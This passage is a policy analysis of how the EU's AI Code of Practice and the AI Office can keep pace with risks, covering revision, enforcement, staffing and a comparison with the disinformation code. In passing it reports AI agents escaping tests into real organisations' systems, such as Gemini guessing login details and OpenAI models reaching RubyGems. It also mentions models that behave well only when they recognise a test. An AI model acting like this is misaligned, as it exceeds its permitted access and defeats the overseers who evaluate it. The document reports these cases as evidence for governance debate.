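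Critics can object that companies are helping to write the standard by which the AI Office will judge them. The objection is stronger for manipulation scenarios and risk tiers, which need only be "appropriate", than for evaluations, which must keep up with outside research. If every large provider presents the same short list of scenarios, the AI Office will struggle to argue that the list is inappropriate, especially if its own officials chaired the discussion.

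Technical cooperation between competitors can turn into illegal collusion. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had used technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. AI companies can safely compare ways to test a model for cyber offence, but an agreement that none of them would run a test for longer than an hour would be much closer to what the carmakers did.

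In the Taskforce's defence, AI companies would copy one another's methods even without it, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. With the Taskforce, a regulator hears the discussion and the public gets a summary. The AI Office could strengthen this defence by publishing any method the group favours, along with the main objections to it, so that researchers could test the method before companies came to rely on it.

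The AI Office is both chair and enforcer, which creates a further difficulty. The formal requests for information that Mätzler describes went out only five weeks after the July meeting. A company that admits in a meeting that its manipulation test barely works is telling the body that can investigate it. Companies may therefore share successes and keep quiet about failures, although other companies would learn more from the failures. The AI Office could ask for anonymous written examples of failed tests, much as the forecasting proposal would remove names from predictions.

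### Companies outside the group

*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter published the day after the announcement, pointed out that Chinese developers had not signed the Code, and neither had Meta. Because only signatories can join, the Taskforce has no direct way to hear from these developers.

The absence of non-signatories matters most for forecasting and marginal risk. Signatories' pooled forecasts would show when those companies expect to reach a dangerous capability, but a developer outside the group might get there first or release a slightly weaker model that anyone can download and modify. A marginal-risk clause is also likely to concern such a developer, which would not be at the meeting to dispute a claim that its model was unsafe.

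The AI Office could fill part of the gap by inviting non-signatories to answer the forecasting questions, since it can hear from third parties without making them members. Meta might accept, because an anonymous answer would not commit it to anything. If Meta refused, the organisers could add forecasts by independent researchers about developers outside the group and publish them separately from the companies' answers.

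## Can a fixed text keep pace? The arguments

Open terms, guidance and the Taskforce can change much of what signatories do while the text stays the same. Sceptics doubt that this is enough. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Testing methods and risks change faster than anyone can revise the Code.
2. The duties that matter depend on details that go out of date.
3. Open terms and guidance do not fill the gap, because providers judge their own compliance.
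4. So an assessment can satisfy the Code and still miss a serious risk.

The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter wanted regular updates, and the think tank interface warned a week after the Code's publication that it could become obsolete without them. Civil society groups are more concerned about who checks the companies.

### Whether revision is too slow

The claim about speed is hard to dispute for testing methods. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in eight months, while the AI Office has promised only to review the Code every two years. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast-changing developments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

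The claim is weaker for risks. In the most alarming events of 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies' systems during a security exercise, after searching the web for information and guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise. The drafters finished their list of four specified risks a year before these incidents became public, but one of the four, "loss of control", still covers them.

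A risk category tends to last longer than a test because it describes a kind of harm without specifying how it comes about. There are exceptions, such as AI research that speeds up while people stay in charge, but they are far fewer than outdated benchmarks.

### Which details go out of date

The Chapter fixes more details on security than on testing, and these details show how a specific rule can last or become outdated. Each company must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The European Commission's text defines one group, "non-state external threats", as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

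In July 2025, an operation comparable to that of ten professionals meant a serious criminal group. Three people with capable AI agents might now do the same work for less money, and the definition still covers them because it requires only that their operation be comparable. The definition is less clear about ten professionals who have agents of their own. If it means ten people working as they did in 2025, an attack by ten professionals with agents is stronger than anything it covers. If it means ten people with the tools that professionals now use, the company's defences have to improve every year. The second reading fits the Chapter's purpose better, and the company must in any case consider other attackers it expects.

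The encryption rule is less likely to become outdated. Companies must store unreleased models with "at least 256-bit security". Cryptographers normally use that phrase to mean that an attack would take about 2^256 steps, not that the key is 256 bits long. If someone finds a faster attack, a method with a 256-bit key may no longer comply. A company may also replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective.

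Out-of-date minimums do limited harm because a broader duty usually still applies, but out-of-date exemptions do more because they remove that duty. For example, a company can skip the six-monthly update for an unchanged model even when a better test has appeared, and it can use a model released before July 2025 as a reference even if it never fully assessed that model.

The exemption from security measures under Commitment 6 avoids this defect. It covers any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, so the threshold rises automatically as downloadable models improve. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The drafters could have written the other exemptions similarly. The claim about outdated details is true of perhaps half a dozen provisions, and a short revision could fix most of them.

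### Who checks the provider's judgement

The argument rests mostly on the claim that providers judge themselves. If the AI Office could examine every choice a company made, "state of the art" would be about as demanding as the science allows. Martino Lena argues that the Office instead relies on definitions it has little power over when it enforces the rules, and that even the meaning of "frontier" depends partly on providers' own criteria.

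Legally, a signatory makes only the first judgment. The AI Office can then ask for its reasons, test the model and eventually impose a fine. Whether companies are judging themselves in practice depends on how far the Office uses those powers, and there are now a few months of evidence on this.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, under the modest title "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

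- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

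The questions about outside evaluators are central because an evaluator with good access can check the company's own judgement. Virkkunen did not mention questions about how companies choose their tests or decide when to stop testing, although the Article 55 questions may well have included some. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

In Soares's article, Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, calls the requests a necessary first step that is not enough by itself. An incident from May 2026 supports him. OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI never filed the report the AI Act required. Reporting is among a provider's clearest duties. A large company that misses it could more easily fall short of a duty as vague as "state-of-the-art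 elicitation" without anyone noticing. However, the Commission had no power to fine OpenAI at the time, and companies may report more reliably now.

A better-known complaint is weaker evidence. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, said the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. This conflicts with the account that OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public.

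The Office now also has a complaint tool, a channel for businesses that build on the models and a tool for whistleblowers, which the chairs had requested. None of these depends on what companies choose to disclose. An engineer who knows that the safety team is testing with last year's set-up can tell the Office directly, but may be taking a considerable risk. Earlier drafts of the Code had their own whistleblower provisions, but the final text only refers to an existing EU directive, which interface thinks would probably not protect employees in the United States.

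### Thirty-six people, or forty

The AI Office can challenge a company's choice of test only if someone there understands the test. Stan counted 36 people in the responsible unit in July 2026, and Uuk cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the Office's AI safety unit in September. The chairs wanted 100 people in that unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030.

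By interface's count, about 33 models already exceeded the Act's compute threshold in July 2025. With 36 people, the unit would have roughly one per model, and with 100 it would have about three. Each model needs an assessment of at least four risks, and someone who can judge a virology test probably can't also judge a hacking test. The ratio is only a rough guide, because one report can cover several models and many models need only a partial assessment. But the unit also had to handle that summer's incidents.

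The chairs were as concerned about whom the Commission hires as about how many people it hires. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which hires quickly, pays experts far more than government normally does, and approaches them directly, including on trips to California. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, which should help improve the Office's work but adds only one person.

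Outside contractors can supply some of the missing skills. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. It covered the four specified risks, wider social risks and a tool for testing AI agents. This could give the Office tests that no provider had designed. The Office would still need its own staff who could tell a good test from a bad one, particularly since many qualified contractors also want work from providers.

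Benifei thinks the Office has enough legal power but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that another difficulty is that a provider can answer a challenge by saying it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments in the Code. He also wants regulators to spell out the safeguards they might demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem.

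### What the November letter asks for

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they asked for full enforcement of both the AI Act and the Code. They want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results.

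The Office could verify companies' results by rerunning only a sample of their evaluations. Suppose it reran one in ten, chosen at random. A company that submitted eight a year would have about a 57% chance of having at least one checked in a given year. If the company had reported 13 successful attacks out of 20 and the Office found 17, they would be disagreeing about a measurement, which is much easier to resolve than a dispute over what "state of the art" means.

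The letter's main demands concern enforcement rather than a new text, which seems right for this part of the dispute. If providers judge their own compliance because nobody has the time or skill to check them, they will do the same under a revised Code. The best evidence for the sceptics' third claim is therefore also evidence against revision as the main remedy.

### Whether the conclusion follows

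The conclusion that an assessment can satisfy the Code and still miss a serious risk is true, but it is weaker than it sounds because it applies to any code. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could defeat the best existing methods, even if the Code had been updated that day. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the Code were easy to revise and the AI Office had 500 experts.

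"Satisfy the Code" can also mean either satisfying the AI Office or keeping the Code's commitments. A company that runs an outdated test and hears no objection has satisfied the AI Office but broken its commitment to the state of the art. This is a serious practical problem, but not a defect in the wording. To show that the wording is at fault, a sceptic needs an example of a company that does everything the Chapter requires and still misses a risk that a better text would have made it find.

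Different wording in the Code would change the assessment in some cases. A company could decide in good faith that faster AI research is not a systemic risk for its model, and assess it no further. It could also go months without updating a Model Report because its model had not changed. But different wording would not change the assessment where a company fails to run a better test that it is already required to run.

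### The case for legal certainty

People who would leave the text alone also have several arguments, of which companies care most about legal certainty. With a fixed text, a company can learn from a 2025 document what it must do in 2027 and plan its tests, staff and contracts around it. interface expected the Code to provide this certainty and to be the practical route for most providers.

Meta drew the opposite conclusion about the same text. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign, saying that the Code introduced legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. The announcement did not list those measures. But the complaint about uncertainty has some basis, since a company that promises to match the forefront of research cannot know in advance what that will require.

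Google signed the Code but worried that the Act and the Code might slow the development of AI in Europe. Its concerns included delays to approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Earlier that month, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Mistral was one of them, but it later signed the Code.

The argument from certainty is therefore weaker than it looks, because companies' duties change with the science and with guidance even when the text stays the same. A revision that replaced a vague phrase with a specific method could leave a company more certain of its position. Companies have most reason to fear unexpected revisions, and the regular schedule that the chairs recommended would mostly prevent those.

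### Terms that were meant to last

Another defence is that the open terms were deliberate. According to interface, specific rules may be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. Legislators addressed the first problem by putting "state of the art" in the Act, and the Code was supposed to address the second by adding detail. In recital (i), signatories also accepted that reading the Chapter according to its purpose is particularly important to keep it "effective, relevant, and future-proof".

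Some providers like this approach. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it argued that policies have to stay flexible because AI changes so quickly. The Commission seems content as well. Soares reports that after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

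But the people who chose the open terms did not think they were enough. The chairs asked for an updating mechanism on the day the Code came out. Ema Prović, who works at the AI Office, co-wrote interface's brief, which calls for a formal way to update the technical provisions on a regular and predictable schedule. The brief gives only its authors' own views. Open terms delay the need to change the text, probably by years for testing methods, but not where an exemption's meaning is already clear.

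### The fear of a weaker text

Some people who find the Code too weak may still prefer not to reopen it, because they could end up with a weaker one. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, gives them reason for caution because it postponed rules for high-risk systems (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

Civil society groups objected both to the delay and to the way it came about. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter from experts and organisations, complained that the supposedly "technical changes" proposed were far more than technical. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* called the delay a dangerous precedent that could encourage further requests to loosen the rules. It observed that the Commission had accepted the industry's argument about late standards without mentioning its own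 power to write temporary specifications.

Both groups were writing about the Act. A weaker Code would leave Article 55 of the Act unchanged, and the Commission would have to find the new text adequate before companies could rely on it. But the Code may also be easier to weaken, because no parliament votes on it and companies would be unlikely to refuse to sign something less demanding. Provisions already disappeared in the first round of drafting, when large-scale discrimination came off the compulsory list and the performance indicators and whistleblower provisions were dropped entirely.

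Although the Omnibus weakened some rules, it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, 高 notes, and it left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The political mood has also changed since the Code came out. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the call to slow down, and von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss the pace of development. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, she and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate more, given how it might disadvantage Europe if other countries did not follow.

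A revision in 2027 might thus be stricter than one in 2025 would have been. The danger also depends on how much the AI Office reopens. Companies have less to bargain with if it proposes one new risk and two corrected exemptions than if it reopens the whole Chapter.

### The disinformation code as a precedent

The EU has already revised a voluntary code for large technology companies. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The code has since been fully rewritten, and its legal status has changed.

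| Date | Step | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | The industry publishes the first code | 0 |
| September 2020 | The Commission publishes its assessment | 24 |
| May 2021 | The Commission issues guidance on a stronger code | 32 |
| June 2022 | Signatories present the strengthened code | 45 |
| February 2025 | The Commission and national regulators endorse it under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | 77 |
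| July 2025 | The new status takes effect | 82 |

In 2018, before anyone signed the code, an advisory group of media organisations, fact-checkers, consumer groups and academics objected that it had no meaningful commitments or measurable objectives. Two years later the Commission found much the same. Platforms applied the code unevenly and did not share definitions, and the lack of common indicators made it difficult to tell whether anything had improved. The pandemic had meanwhile made false health information a political priority.

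Even then, the new text came 21 months after the assessment. If the AI Office finished its first review in July 2027 and needed as long, a revised AI Code would arrive in April 2029. The AI Office could probably move faster, because independent experts wrote the AI Code and did not need every company to agree. The companies and other signatories wrote the disinformation code themselves, and 34 organisations signed it.

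The 2022 revision of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation shows that reopening a code need not weaken it. The new text had 44 commitments and 128 measures, with indicators and regular reports. One reason for the stronger text was that the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act at the same time. Platforms expected binding duties and could use a credible code to help meet them. AI providers already have both binding duties and a Code that the Commission accepts, so they have less to gain from agreeing to a stricter one.

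Twitter's departure from the EU's disinformation code is weak evidence about the effects of revising a code. Twitter signed the strengthened version in June 2022 and withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company, so the change of owner explains the withdrawal better than the revision does. Leaving did not release the company from the DSA, just as a provider that left the AI Code would still have to comply with Article 55.

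The events of 2025 are more worrying for the AI Code. The text of the disinformation code hardly changed when it came under the DSA, but signatories had to state again which parts they accepted, and several large platforms accepted less than before. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. AI providers have less room to do this, because they can opt out of a whole chapter but apparently not of single measures. It would be unwise to let them opt out of single measures in a revised Code.

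The comparison has limits. Two laboratories can test whether a model can break into a server and compare their results, but whether a platform should label a post as false is a political question, and companies changed their minds about it as American politics changed. The disinformation code also has no general duty to match the forefront of research, so it depended more on revision to stay useful. The AI Code could probably go longer without a new text.

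The older code now has one advantage, though. Since July 2025, the independent auditors who examine the largest platforms each year under the DSA also check whether the platforms keep their commitments under the code. The AI Act requires no such audit of model providers, so the checking falls to evaluators the companies hire and to the AI Office's small safety unit.
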